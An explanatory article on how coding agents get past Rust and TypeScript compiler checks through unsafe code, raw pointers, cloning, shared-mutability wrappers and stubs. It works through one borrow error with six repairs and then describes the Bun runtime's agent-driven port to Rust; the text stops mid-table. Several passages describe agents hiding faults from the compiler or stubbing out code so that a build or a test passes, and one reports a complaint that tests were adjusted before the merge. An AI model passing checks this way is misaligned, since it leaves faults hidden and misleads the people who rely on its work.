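# How coding agents get past type and borrow checks: unsafe code, cloning and shared-mutability wrappers

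## What the compiler checks and how code can opt out

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and most compilers reject code that breaks the language's rules. The compiler for Rust, a language for fast low-level software, is unusually strict because it checks how a program uses memory as well as whether the types match. TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, checks less. Both languages have escape hatches, which are legal features that switch off or weaken a check at a chosen spot. Programmers have long relied on them, and coding agents now use them too. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs the compiler and the tests, reads the output and tries again, without a person at each step.

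### The agent's loop

*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes how the agent might handle a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The output of each command goes back into the model's input, so the model can base each edit on the latest error.

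Rust code must compile before tests can run it. Szoke (2026), in *Why Rust is the Ideal Language for Vibe-Coding*, argued that this is a reason to pair agents with Rust. A model's first draft is wrong more often than it would be in Python or TypeScript, but the compiler's messages identify the rejected operation and often include a suggested fix, which the model can use in its next draft. Szoke maintains Rust software at the monitoring company Sentry and based his argument on experience; he offered no benchmark comparing agents across languages.

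*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program sends the model the conversation so far, and the model replies with either a tool call, such as a shell command, or a message to the user. If the reply is a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. If the reply is a message, the turn ends. Nothing in this basic mechanism requires the code to compile before the turn ends.

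Users can set a firmer condition with /goal, a command that, according to Anthropic's documentation, keeps Claude Code working until the condition holds. The first example there is moving a module to a new interface until every call site compiles and the tests pass. After each turn, a second, smaller model reads the conversation and classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible. It doesn't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what has already appeared in the conversation. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends countable criteria, such as the number of tests passed, so that the working model doesn't have to determine what is good enough.

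That advice is sensible, but its effect depends heavily on how the condition is worded. If the condition is only that the build succeeds, an edit can satisfy it by either repairing a fault or hiding the fault from the compiler. The /goal documentation suggests adding constraints on what must not change, and a user could forbid new escape hatches in the same way.

### Ownership, borrowing and lifetimes

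Programs keep data of changing size on the heap, a region of memory that they request in pieces and must release. C programmers release it by hand, while JavaScript and Python release it automatically as the program runs. Rust determines at compile time when to release it, using a system called ownership. Rust's *What Is Ownership* gives three rules: every value has an owner, there is only one owner at a time, and the program discards the value when the owner goes out of scope (reaches the end of the region of code where it is valid). Assigning a string from one variable to another moves it, and the compiler then rejects any further use of the first variable. Otherwise both variables would release the same memory, an error called a double free, which can corrupt the program's other data.

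Moving a value every time code needs it would be tedious, so Rust lets code borrow the value through a reference, which gives access without ownership. Rust's *References* reduces the model to two rules. A reference cannot outlive the thing it refers to, and a mutable reference, which permits changes, cannot coexist with another usable route to the same data. Any number of read-only references can coexist. A reference's lifetime runs from its creation to its last use. The borrow checker, a part of the compiler, enforces these rules.

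An example in Brown University's *References and Borrowing*, a chapter of an interactive Rust textbook, shows why the rules exist. Here it is with other names. Suppose `scores` is a vector (a list that can grow) holding three numbers:

```rust
let third = &scores[2];
scores.push(40);
println!("{third}");
```

The first line borrows the third element, the second appends a fourth and the last prints the borrowed one. If the vector has room for exactly three numbers, the append must request a larger block of memory, copy the numbers across and release the old block. `third` would still point into the old block, so the last line would read memory the program has already released, a bug called use after free. Rust rejects the program with error E0502 because the append needs to borrow `scores` as mutable while an immutable borrow is still in use.

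In Brown University's explanation, the borrow checker tracks permissions to read, write and own. The first line removes the write and own permissions from `scores` until the last use of `third`. The append needs the write permission but comes before that last use, so the compiler reports an error. Swapping the second and third lines lets the program compile, because the borrow then ends before the append. In the original order, the compiler rejects the append even if the vector has spare room, because it does not check capacity.

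The same ban on sharing and changing data at once also rules out data races, in which one thread writes to memory while another reads or writes it without coordination. (Threads are strands of a program that run at the same time.) Safe Rust therefore excludes use after free, double free and data races, but it allows many other faults. In its handbook on unsafe code, the Rust project classes deadlocks (threads waiting for each other forever), memory leaks, other kinds of race condition and deleting the production database as "safe". Logic errors are also allowed. Rustmax's *Behavior not considered unsafe*, a copy of a chapter from the language reference, mentions hash tables whose keys change while they are inside the table. Such code compiles, but the program may return wrong results or never finish.

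The borrow checker also rejects some safe code. In *The Usability of Ownership*, Crichton (2020) stressed that a borrow error may come from code that really breaks the ownership rules or from a limit of the analysis, and that a programmer has to know which before choosing a fix. Brown University's *Fixing Ownership Errors* gives an example of such a limit. A program can safely change one element of an array while reading a different element, but the checker rejects it because it treats all the elements of an array as one place. In general, the checker cannot know the value of an index before the program runs.

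### Unsafe code, undefined behaviour and soundness

Rust's `unsafe` keyword lets programmers write code that the compiler cannot verify. Brown University's *Unsafe Rust* lists five extra operations that the keyword allows: following a raw pointer, calling a function marked unsafe, using a global variable that can change, implementing an unsafe trait (a set of methods with promises the compiler cannot check), and reading a union (a type whose fields share the same memory). The programmer, rather than the compiler, must guarantee memory safety for these operations.

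All other checks stay on inside an unsafe block, including the borrow checker. Klabnik (2018), in *You can't turn off the borrow checker in Rust*, addresses the common belief that unsafe code disables it. The example program makes a shared and a mutable reference to one number, and the compiler rejects it even when those two lines are in an unsafe block.

Code can get around the borrow checker with a raw pointer, a memory address that the checker does not track. Any code can create one, but reading or writing through it requires an unsafe block. The three-line example compiles if `third` becomes a raw pointer and the final line goes in an unsafe block, but it then reads memory that the program has already released. On a given run it may well print the right number, because the old value may still be there.

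That read is undefined behaviour, an operation that the language forbids and gives no meaning to, so the compiled program may do anything. Compilers optimise on the assumption that undefined behaviour never happens, so a fault on one line can show up elsewhere or only in an optimised build. Rust's *Behavior considered undefined* states that the consequences extend to the entire program, and that undefined behaviour is still forbidden in `unsafe` code, where the programmer becomes responsible for avoiding it.

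The same document defines unsafe code as sound if no safe code that uses it can trigger undefined behaviour, and unsound otherwise. The standard library function `split_at_mut` illustrates this requirement. It takes a mutable slice (a view of part of a list) and returns two non-overlapping mutable halves. A version in safe Rust fails to compile because the borrow checker treats the halves as two mutable borrows of the same slice. The version Brown University explains first asserts that the split point lies within the slice, then builds the halves from raw pointers in an unsafe block.

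The function still compiles without that assertion. Every existing caller may pass a valid split point, and every test may succeed. But the function is unsound, because in an optimised build a safe caller could request a split past the end and get a slice that runs into memory belonging to something else. A sound function must rule this out for every safe caller that anyone could write, and a test suite tries only a few of them.

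### How TypeScript differs

TypeScript checks that values fit their declared types, then erases the types and emits ordinary JavaScript, so nothing checks values against those types when the program runs. Three features let code opt out of the compiler's check. The compiler accepts a value of type `any` anywhere and allows any operation on it. A type assertion, such as `reply as User`, makes the compiler treat `reply` as a `User` without converting or testing it. A non-null assertion, written as `!` after an expression, makes the compiler assume that a value is present. If such an assumption is wrong, the program throws an error at a later line or continues with a wrong value, but memory stays intact because the JavaScript engine manages it. By default, the compiler emits JavaScript even for code with type errors, so whether an error blocks the code depends on the build gate, the automatic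 check that code must pass before it can be merged.

Szoke counts Rust's lack of an `any` type in its favour. That is fair for safe Rust, but unsafe Rust has `transmute`, which reinterprets the bits of one type as another.

### Four ways past a compiler error

When the compiler rejects code, a programmer or an agent can restructure it to satisfy the rule it broke. The alternatives to restructuring fall into four groups.

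| Way past the error | In Rust | In TypeScript | If the error pointed to a real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the check off | Raw pointers in an unsafe block | `any`, type assertions, non-null assertions | The fault remains, and the compiler no longer reports it |
| Move the check to run time | `Rc`/`RefCell`, `Arc`/`Mutex`, `unwrap` | An explicit test of the value | The program stops, waits or takes another branch when the fault occurs |
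| Copy the data | `clone` | Seldom arises, as there is no borrow checker | The conflict disappears, but changes to one copy do not reach the other |
| Remove the code that fails | A stub such as `todo!()`, or a deletion | A stub that throws an error, or a deletion | The feature is missing |

The paired names in the Rust column are shared-mutability wrappers, which let several owners change one value. The program checks for conflicts as it runs. `Rc` counts the owners within a single thread, and `RefCell` tracks the current borrows and halts the program if two of them conflict. `Arc` and `Mutex` do the equivalent across threads, except that a thread waits if the value is in use. `unwrap` takes the content out of a value that may be empty, and stops the program if it is.

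Counting the clones in a file can be misleading because some copy much less data than others. Calling `clone` on a string or a vector duplicates the contents, whereas `Rc::clone` copies only a pointer, as Brown University points out.

### What counts as a shortcut

None of these constructs is a fault in itself, so counting them proves little. Here, an escape hatch, copy, wrapper or stub is a shortcut if it got the code past a compiler error when an available repair would have kept both the check and the intended behaviour.

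The test builds on a question that Brown University tells learners to ask about rejected code: is the program actually unsafe? If it is, the repair has to deal with the cause. Otherwise, the programmer has to work around a limit of the checker, and the first place to look is the standard library, where a function such as `split_at_mut` may already contain the necessary unsafe code. The test's clause about behaviour also rules out some changes that compile. In one of Brown University's examples, a function that formats a person's name fails to compile because it adds a title to a list that it may only read. Letting the function change the list makes the code compile, but it does not count as a repair because the caller then finds an extra entry in a list that it had only lent out.

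Each construct passes the test in some cases. A call into a C library requires an unsafe block because the Rust compiler cannot check what the C code does. Cloning a short string once at start-up takes almost no time or memory and may be the clearest code available. A cache that several threads read and update needs something like `Arc` and `Mutex`. In Szoke's example, a hundred concurrent tasks increment one counter. The compiler rejects `Rc` and `RefCell` because they are not safe to send between threads, and the right fix is to use `Arc` and `Mutex` instead. A stub is also legitimate if the person who assigned the work asked for a skeleton first.

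To apply the test, somebody has to name the better repair. The test also can't establish motive, since the same unsafe block could come from a model that failed to find the restructuring or from one instructed to translate old code line by line.

Human programmers take all four routes too. An undated survey from Rust's early years, Stanford University's *Unsafe in Rust*, analysed 3,638 packages from the language's public registry and found at least one unsafe function or block in 1,048 of them, about 29 per cent. Just under 12 per cent of the unsafe functions and blocks only called foreign code, such as C libraries. The rest did other things as well or instead, and the survey doesn't show how much of that could have been done in safe code.

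When code uses a value that has moved elsewhere, the compiler's error message may suggest cloning it "if the performance cost is acceptable". Course notes from Hofstra University tell students to ignore that suggestion and say that many newcomers overuse `clone` to escape the borrow checker. *Ownership, memory model*, a guide for experienced programmers, advises readers to try the compiler's suggestions first and, if those fail, to "flail semi-randomly" through the tactics they know until the program compiles, at which point "it is correct". Though jokingly worded, the advice is close to sound practice for memory safety in safe Rust. It no longer holds once the tactics include an unsafe block, and a program that compiles may still not do what the programmer wanted.

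## One borrow error and six ways to repair it

In the program below, `Inventory` is a struct (a record with named fields) that holds a list of stock items and a list of log lines. The method `check` goes through the items and calls `note` for each one that is running low.

```rust
struct Item {
    name: String,
    count: u32,
}

struct Inventory {
    items: Vec<Item>,
    log: Vec<String>,
}

impl Inventory {
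    fn note(&mut self, name: &str) {
        self.log.push(format!("low stock: {name}"));
    }

    fn check(&mut self) {
        for item in &self.items {
            if item.count < 5 {
                self.note(&item.name);
            }
        }
    }
}
```

`note` takes `&mut self`, so it needs a mutable borrow of the whole inventory. But the loop holds an immutable borrow of `items`, which is part of the inventory, until it ends. So the compiler rejects the call to `note` with error E0502, as it rejected the append in the `scores` example.

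This program would be safe to run, because `note` changes only the log and the loop reads only the items. But the compiler checks a call only against the method's signature (the line that lists what the method takes and returns), not its body. In *Borrowing references to struct attributes*, a thread on Rust's user forum about the same conflict, one contributor defended this rule, arguing that two fields may have to stay consistent for a safety reason the compiler cannot see, so a method whose signature covers the whole struct should get exclusive use of it. The rule also lets a programmer rewrite the body of `note` without breaking code that calls it.

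Rust's *Error code E0502* recommends ending the other borrow before the mutable access. Swapping two lines did this in the `scores` example, but it won't work inside this loop because the loop borrows the list until it finishes. Six other edits make the program compile. To compare them, suppose the project has one test that creates an inventory of ten hammers, eight saws and two drills, runs `check`, and asserts that `inv.log.len()` is 1.

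### Cloning the list

The smallest edit adds one call to the first line of the loop:

```rust
for item in &self.items.clone() {
```

The loop now reads a copy, so nothing else is borrowing the inventory when `note` runs. `Item` also needs the line `#[derive(Clone)]`, which makes the compiler generate the copying code, and with that line added the test passes.

The time and memory needed to clone the list depend on what it holds. A vector stores its items in one block of memory, and each name is a string with a block of its own. Cloning 100,000 items with names therefore takes 100,001 allocations, all of which the program releases when the loop ends. On a 64-bit machine each `Item` takes 32 bytes, so the copied list needs 3.2 megabytes before counting the text of the names. If each allocation and its later release together take 30 nanoseconds, a plausible figure, they add about 3 milliseconds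 to every call to `check`, even when no item is low. That is negligible in a nightly job but not in a server that runs `check` on every request.

Copying can also change what the program does. Suppose a later task is to flag each item that `check` has reported, and `Item` gains a field `flagged`:

```rust
for item in &mut self.items.clone() {
    if item.count < 5 {
        item.flagged = true;
        self.note(&item.name);
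    }
}
```

The loop sets the flags on the copy, which the program discards when the loop ends, so no item in the inventory is ever flagged. The code still compiles without a warning about the lost flags, and the test passes because the log has the one expected line. *Clone to satisfy the borrow checker*, a chapter in an online book of Rust design patterns, calls this kind of clone an anti-pattern, a common but poor solution. It warns of such lost changes and treats a clone that makes a borrow error disappear as a sign of trouble.

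### Putting the log in a RefCell

A `RefCell` lets code change a value through a shared reference. If the log goes inside one, `note` no longer needs the inventory mutably:

```rust
struct Inventory {
    items: Vec<Item>,
    log: RefCell<Vec<String>>,
}

fn note(&self, name: &str) {
    self.log.borrow_mut().push(format!("low stock: {name}"));
}
```

The loop stays as it was and now compiles. The test needs an edit, though, because `log` has a new type: `inv.log.len()` becomes `inv.log.borrow().len()`.

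Rust's *Module cell* explains that `borrow` and `borrow_mut` first check the `RefCell`'s record of current borrows. If a new borrow would break the borrow checker's rule, the thread panics, meaning it stops with an error message. Each log line therefore requires a quick check and a counter update, without copying the list.

The panic is easy to provoke. Here somebody adds a heading to the log before the loop:

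```rust
fn check(&self) {
    let mut log = self.log.borrow_mut();
    log.push("stock check".to_string());
    for item in &self.items {
        if item.count < 5 {
            self.note(&item.name); // panics
        }
    }
}
```

The variable `log` holds a guard, a value that keeps the borrow open. According to Rust's *Struct RefCell*, the borrow lasts until the guard goes out of scope, which here is the end of the function. An ordinary reference's borrow would have ended after its last use, on the second line. So when `note` tries to borrow the log, it is still borrowed and the program panics. This happens only if some item is low, so a test with full shelves would pass, but the first shortage in the warehouse would stop the program. Writing `self.log.borrow_mut().push(...)` as a single statement avoids the problem, because the guard is dropped at the end of that statement. Code that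 expects an overlap can call `try_borrow_mut`, which returns an error instead of panicking.

Ferrous Systems' *Shared Mutability (Cell, RefCell)*, part of a Rust training course, says the trade-off is that the program might now compile but might also panic. A panic is still much better than reading freed memory, because it happens at the conflicting borrow and leaves other data intact.

Programmers often put a `RefCell` inside an `Rc`. Cloning the `Rc` adds one to its count of owners, dropping an owner subtracts one, and the program releases the value when the count reaches zero. This inventory has only one owner, so it doesn't need an `Rc`. Wrapping the whole inventory in both types would be worse than unnecessary:

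```rust
let inv = shared.borrow();
for item in &inv.items {
    if item.count < 5 {
        shared.borrow_mut().note(&item.name); // panics
    }
}
```

With a `RefCell` around everything, the original conflict remains, but the compiler accepts it and the program panics at the first low item. A `RefCell` around only the log avoids the conflict by separating the two pieces of data.

### Using Arc and Mutex in a single thread

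With the multi-threaded pair, `Arc` and `Mutex`, the edit looks much like the previous one:

```rust
log: Arc<Mutex<Vec<String>>>,

fn note(&self, name: &str) {
    self.log.lock().unwrap().push(format!("low stock: {name}"));
}
```

`Arc` counts owners as `Rc` does, but with atomic operations, which another thread cannot interrupt halfway. RustWiki's *Shared-State Concurrency*, a copy of a chapter from the main Rust textbook, explains that if two threads updated an ordinary count at once, the count could be wrong, and the program might release the value too early or never. `Mutex` protects the value itself. A thread must take the lock before it can reach the data, and other threads wait until the lock's guard goes out of scope, which releases the lock.

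In a single-threaded program, no other thread can hold the lock or change the reference count. Rust's *Struct Arc* notes that atomic operations are slower than ordinary memory accesses, and calls `Rc` a safe default because the compiler catches any attempt to send one to another thread. A programmer can therefore start with `Rc` and let the compiler report when it no longer suffices. In the inventory, the `Arc` does nothing useful because the log has a single owner, and it adds an allocation when the program creates the inventory. Taking and releasing an uncontended lock for each log line takes little time compared with cloning the list.

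The heading example fails differently with `lock().unwrap()` in place of `borrow_mut()`, because `check` holds the lock while `note` tries to take it again on the same thread. According to Rust's documentation for `Mutex`, the exact behaviour is unspecified, but the second call will not return and might panic or deadlock. In *Double-lock at compile-time*, another forum thread, a programmer asked whether the compiler could catch a short program that locks the same mutex twice. It can't, though a call to `try_lock` detects the held lock at run time. If the program deadlocks, a test that reaches the second `lock` call hangs without a failure message until it is stopped.

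If a thread panics while it holds the lock, the mutex becomes "poisoned", and later calls to `lock` return an error because the data may be half-changed. The `unwrap` turns that error into another panic, so one failure can spread to every thread that uses the log.

### Reading the list through a raw pointer

The next version hides the loop's borrow from the compiler:

```rust
fn check(&mut self) {
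    let items: *const Vec<Item> = &self.items;
    for item in unsafe { &*items } {
        if item.count < 5 {
            self.note(&item.name);
        }
    }
}
```

The first line stores the address of the list in a raw pointer. The unsafe block turns that pointer back into a reference, but the compiler no longer tracks it as a borrow of `self`. The code copies nothing and adds no run-time checks. As long as `note` only writes to the log, the loop works correctly and the test passes.

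It stops being correct when somebody extends `note` to place an order as well:

```rust
fn note(&mut self, name: &str) {
    self.log.push(format!("low stock: {name}"));
    self.items.push(Item {
        name: format!("{name} (on order)"),
        count: 20,
    });
}
```

If the list has no spare room, `push` moves the items to a new block of memory and releases the old one, as in the `scores` example. The loop's pointer into the old block is then a dangling pointer, an address that no longer holds the data, so the next pass reads released memory, which is undefined behaviour.

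The simple test doesn't catch the fault because only the drills are low and they are last in the list, so the loop ends before it reads from the old block. If the hammers were low instead, the loop would read released memory on its next pass, though it might still find the old values there. The new code in `note` looks harmless and contains no `unsafe`, so a reviewer who sees only that change has no reason to suspect the fault, which is in a line of `check` that the change doesn't touch.

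### Stubbing out the call

An agent can also remove the operation that the compiler rejects:

```rust
if item.count < 5 {
    todo!("record low stock for {}", item.name);
}
```

`todo!` satisfies the compiler but panics if the program reaches it. The simple test fails because the drills trigger the panic, but a test with full shelves passes. If a comment replaces the call, `check` runs to the end and logs nothing, so a test that only calls `check` passes regardless of stock levels. The compiler may warn that `note` is unused, but warnings don't stop a build by default.

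### Borrowing the two fields separately

The remaining repair makes visible to the compiler that the loop and the log don't overlap:

```rust
fn check(&mut self) {
    for item in &self.items {
        if item.count < 5 {
            self.log.push(format!("low stock: {}", item.name));
        }
    }
}
```

The loop borrows `items` and the `push` borrows `log`. Rust's *Splitting Borrows* explains that the borrow checker tracks a struct's fields individually, so a program can hold a mutable borrow of one field while it uses another. quinedot's *Understand borrows within a function* gives the same pattern inside a method that takes `&mut self`, as the method here does.

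This version uses no copy, counter or lock, and the compiler still checks everything. If somebody later writes `self.items.push(...)` inside the loop, the compiler will report E0502 again, this time for a real fault.

Moving the body of `note` into the loop is fine if it is one line but awkward if it is twenty. Telex TUI's *Rust Patterns That Matter #7* recommends functions that take the fields separately. `note` could take `log: &mut Vec<String>` in place of `&mut self`, and the loop would call `Self::note(&mut self.log, &item.name)`, but the other callers of `note` would need the same edit. *Struct decomposition for independent borrowing*, from the same design patterns book as the chapter on cloning, suggests splitting a large struct into smaller ones, which often improves the design in other ways. The log could become a separate struct with a `note` method, and the loop would call `self.log.note(&item.name)`.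 This is probably the best version if the log is going to grow.

If `note` has to add items during the check, the conflict is real and separate borrows cannot help. The borrow of the list has to end before the call. The code can collect the names of the low items first, finish the loop, and then call `note` for each name. It can also loop over positions instead of items, as a contributor suggested in *Trying to figure this one out*, a forum thread about a game that loops over its players and calls a method on the whole game. For the inventory, both ways require cloning the name of each low item, so that the name doesn't borrow from the list during the call. With twelve low items among 100,000, that means twelve small copies. The clones don't bypass any of the compiler's checks, and cloning is the right repair here.

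### The six repairs compared

| Repair | Compiles | Passes the simple test | Added run-time cost | What can go wrong | What a reviewer sees in the diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone the list | Yes | Yes | 100,001 allocations per call for 100,000 named items | Changes to the copy are lost | One `.clone()`, perhaps a `derive` line |
| `RefCell` around the log | Yes | Yes, once the test reads the new type | A check and a counter update per log line | A panic when borrows overlap | A new field type and edits wherever code reads the log |
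| `Arc` and `Mutex` around the log | Yes | Yes, once the test reads the new type | A lock and release per log line, one allocation at the start | A hang or panic on a second lock | The same edits, with thread types in a program that has one thread |
| Raw pointer | Yes | Yes | None | A read of released memory once the list grows | `*const` and `unsafe` |
| Stub | Yes | No | None | The log line is missing, or the program panics | `todo!` or a comment where a call used to be |
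| Separate field borrows | Yes | Yes | None | Callers of a changed helper need edits | A direct `push`, or a helper that takes the log |

All six repairs compile, and only the stub fails the test. The diffs show more of the differences between them. The raw pointer is the most dangerous repair but also the easiest to find, because a search for `unsafe` locates it. The clone adds a single word that is common in ordinary Rust code. To judge it, a reviewer has to know how long the list is and whether anything changes the copy.

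Separate borrows keep both the check and the behaviour, so the other five versions count as shortcuts in this program. They are not equally serious. Cloning a list of three tools, for example, wastes well under a microsecond. The `RefCell` would not be a shortcut if other parts of the program had to run `check` while holding only shared references to the inventory, because separate borrows need `&mut self`.

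### When the compiler itself suggests cloning

An agent that clones may be following a suggestion in the error message. Code that uses a value after moving it gets error E0382, and course material from Ferrous Systems shows the full message for a string passed twice to the function `print_string`. The message first includes a note to consider changing the parameter to borrow the string if the function doesn't need to own it. A hint to clone the string follows, with a caveat about performance and the corrected line `print_string(s.clone());`.

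The better repair comes first in that message, but only as advice. The programmer or the model has to work out the edit, which affects the function and all its callers. The clone comes as a finished one-line edit. Rust's source code labels the clone suggestion `MachineApplicable`, which means a tool can apply it automatically. For a value inside an `Rc` or `Arc`, the wording changes to "clone the value to increment its reference count", and the caveat about performance disappears because copying a pointer takes little work.

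Several related errors carry the hint:

- E0505, for moving a value while something still borrows it. Rust's *When possible, suggest cloning the result of a call*, a change to the compiler from 2024, refined the hint so that it can propose copying what a function returned instead of what went into it.
- E0507, for moving a value out from behind a reference. In the expected output of one compiler test, Rust prints a second suggestion beside the usual hint, with the warning that cloning "might not be your desired behavior".
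- E0508, for moving an element out of an array or slice. Here Rust lists "consider borrowing here" first, with a finished edit of its own.
- E0509, for moving a field out of a type that has its own clean-up code.

All of these concern moves, whereas the inventory's error, E0502, concerns two borrows. The part of the compiler that reports E0502 never calls the function that produces the cloning hint, so an agent that clones the list in `check` is not following a suggestion in the error message. It may have learned the habit from human code or carried it over from E0382.

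The usual hint mentions only speed, although cloning can also lose changes. The compiler withholds the hint when the program takes a mutable reference to the value. A comment in the compiler's code explains that such references are assumed to be "desired for their side-effects", so a clone would not do what the programmer wanted. Anyone can still write `&mut self.items.clone()` by hand.

Rust's longer official explanation, *Error code E0505*, lists three repairs other than calling `clone`: avoid the move, end the borrow first, or make the type one that Rust copies automatically. The compiler's output suggests cloning, so an agent will see these alternatives only if it looks up the error code. The blogger marclove presents the compiler's hint as an advantage for agents because it explains the fault and supplies a fix they can apply. Cloning is harmless in the blog's example, where the value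 is a list of three numbers, but an agent could apply the same edit just as easily to a long list of strings, where it would copy much more data.

### When cloning and wrappers are good engineering

Experienced Rust programmers do not try to eliminate every clone. *Clone to satisfy the borrow checker* describes clones as acceptable in prototypes, in code without tight limits on speed or memory, and where the alternative would be much harder to read. It also makes an exception for programmers who are still learning ownership. That exception lets people make progress while they learn, so it does not seem to apply to code an agent writes for somebody else.

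Many clones copy almost no data. Applications, particularly higher-level ones, often use reference-counted values to pass shared context around, according to a description of one of Rust's project goals. Cloning such a value takes the same short time however much data it refers to, and all the clones share the same data, so a change made through one is visible through the others. In Rust's *Ergonomic ref-counting*, Niko Matsakis, one of the language's lead designers, and Santiago Pastorino proposed making these lightweight clones automatic so that programmers would not have to write the calls.

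In October, Matsakis (2026) argued in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* that, with agents, Rust can now tolerate a bit more "noise" from explicit calls to `clone()` or `share()`, "but not too much", because the main path through the code should stay clear. The remark comes in a passage about performance, where Matsakis reports that agents are very good at tuning existing code and describes a loop in which they use a profiler, a tool that measures where a program spends its time, to find what to improve.

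That is a fair argument about performance. An agent with a profiler could well find the 100,001 allocations in `check` and remove them. Profiling would not reveal the missing flags, since code that changes the wrong copy can still be fast. Matsakis's example in the passage is keeping precise track of how many clones exist of a channel endpoint (one end of a connection between threads), where the explicit call gives the reader useful information. Matsakis was not defending clones as a way around the borrow checker. In the abstract for *RIIIR*, a talk in June 2026, Matsakis had also complained that agents "fail to make best use of Rust's idioms".

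Storing the inventory's list in an `Rc` lets the loop clone a pointer to the list instead of copying the data. The loop reads the list through that pointer, while `note` can use the whole inventory. To change the list, the program calls `make_mut`, which copies the data only if another owner still exists. An order placed during the loop would trigger one full copy, and the loop would safely continue with the old version. This suits data that many parts of a program read and few change. *Struct Arc* recommends the same technique across threads when changes are infrequent.

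`RefCell` suits fewer cases. *Module cell* calls changing data through shared references "something of a last resort", then lists cases that need it. One is data inside an `Rc`, which the program couldn't otherwise change while it has several owners. Another is a method that looks read-only to its callers but keeps a cache. Ferrous Systems gives the example of a blog post that counts its views, since displaying the post shouldn't require permission to edit it. For a number like that, the simpler `Cell` is enough. It copies the value in and out instead of lending references to it, so no borrows can overlap. For a value set only once, `OnceCell` also avoids the run-time borrow check.

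`Arc` and `Mutex` are the right design when several threads must change the same data. `RwLock` is an alternative that allows many readers at once, and for a single counter RustWiki suggests atomic number types, which need no mutex. If several threads used the inventory, the natural design would be `Arc<Mutex<Inventory>>`. This puts the whole inventory behind one lock, so no thread could read the items and the log in an inconsistent state. Each thread would take the lock once and call the version of `check` that borrows the two fields separately. Since `check` takes `&mut self` and contains no locking code, it could not lock the inventory a second time.

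## The Bun port: a million lines of Rust written by Claude

Bun is a runtime, a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a low-level language in which programmers release memory by hand, as in C. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. In May 2026 Sumner used Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun into Rust in 11 days.

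The main account of the port is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner works at Anthropic and used a model the company had not yet released, so the account's favourable judgements come from an interested party. Just before the merge, the team deleted its instructions to the agents and its lists of known faults from the code, but michaellady (2026) recovered many of them and republished them in *Lessons learned*. The analysis in *Lessons learned* relied on AI agents and needed at least one major correction, so the recovered documents are better evidence than the commentary.

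### Why the team left Zig

JavaScript frees memory automatically, while Bun's Zig code freed it by hand, and many values passed between the two. Sumner lists crashes and leaks that resulted. In Bun's HTTP/2 code, for example, a function held pointers into a hash table of open streams while it ran some of the user's JavaScript. If that JavaScript opened another request, the table could move to a new block of memory, and the function would then use pointers to the old block. This is the same fault as in the `scores` example, with a call into JavaScript in place of the append.

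The team's plan for the rewrite, which a Rust forum thread called *TWiR quote of the week* quotes, covers 108 bugs. By its estimate, 75 of them would not compile in a language with destructors, moves and a borrow checker. (A destructor is code that runs automatically when a value goes out of scope. Rust's is called `Drop`.)

That estimate holds for safe Rust. A translation that follows the same pointers inside unsafe blocks will compile with many of the same bugs. It still benefits from destructors, because `Drop` runs automatically, whereas in Zig the programmer has to write a clean-up line everywhere one might be needed.

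Sumner's other option was a strict style guide with custom pointer types, which would have been clumsier than Rust without providing any guarantees. A rewrite by hand would have taken a small team about a year. He decided to spend a week testing whether the new model could do the rewrite, though he did not expect it to work.

### Eleven days, 64 agents

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner chose to translate all of it at once. He wanted the Rust to look like a mechanical translation, with the same architecture, so that the team could still maintain it. Reducing the unsafe code could wait until after the release of version 1.4.

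Sumner first spent about three hours talking with Claude about how Zig patterns should map to Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide, PORTING.md. Agents then traced how long the data behind each pointer field had to live and recorded a Rust type for each field in a table. michaellady counted 2,253 rows in the table.

After a trial on three files, Sumner started the agents on all 1,448. About two minutes later they were undoing each other's work, because one had set aside everybody's unsaved changes and another had brought them back. Sumner banned the commands that caused this, as well as slow ones such as those that run the compiler, and divided the work among four copies of the repository with 16 agents on each. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. The system produced about 1,300 lines a minute at its peak, though none of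 the code worked yet.

The agents wrote these drafts without compiling them. The next step was to get each crate, Rust's unit of compilation, to compile. Once agents had resolved the circular dependencies between crates, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner used as a work queue. A script ran the compiler on a crate and saved the errors, grouped by file. One agent fixed a batch, two reviewed the fixes and another applied the corrections. The compiler ran only at the start of each round, so each fix was reviewed before it was compiled.

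Crashes and failing tests went through the same kind of queue. After the first run on Bun's build servers, 972 test files were failing, and two days later 23 were left. On 14 May the whole suite passed on all six platforms, including 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million assertions on Linux. Sumner merged the port the same day, adding just over a million lines. At public prices, the model's work up to that point would have cost around $165,000. Anderson (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI* that only days earlier Sumner had said there was "a very high chance" that all the code would be thrown out.

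### Agents reviewing agents

Each reviewing agent worked in a separate conversation and saw only the diff, not the writing agent's reasoning. It was told to assume the code was wrong and find out how.

One bug the reviewers caught involved closing a pipe to another process. The Rust code held the pipe in a `Box`, which owns a value on the heap and frees it on going out of scope, and called libuv, a C library, to close it. But libuv closes a pipe slightly later and keeps its address until then. Rust would already have freed the pipe, so libuv would have used freed memory, and its closing function would have freed that memory a second time. The code compiled because the borrow checker does not track pointers that a C library keeps. The fix was `Box::leak`, which stops Rust from freeing the value automatically. The guide bans `Box::leak` as a way to satisfy a lifetime, but it is correct here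 because the closing function frees the pipe.

According to michaellady, no person gave the pull request (the proposed change on GitHub) an approving review. Sumner read a lot of the Rust side by side with the Zig, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences and enforcing the guide. Liu (2026) objects that nobody has read the whole codebase, and that passing tests don't show how it behaves on error paths, under stress or with several threads. The objection is fair. Even at a fast 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need about 25 working weeks to read a million lines.

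michaellady also complains that the team adjusted tests to suit the new code shortly before the merge. At least one adjustment looks justified. A test expected an error from a configuration file nested 25,000 levels deep, but the Rust parser uses less stack memory and simply read the file.

### What the guide allowed

PORTING.md had a rule for each of the usual ways past a compiler error:

| Construct | Rule for the agents |
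|---|---|
| Unsafe block | Use it where the Zig was already unsafe, and give the reason in a comment |
| Raw pointer to satisfy the borrow checker | Never. Save the length or index, end the borrow, then borrow again |
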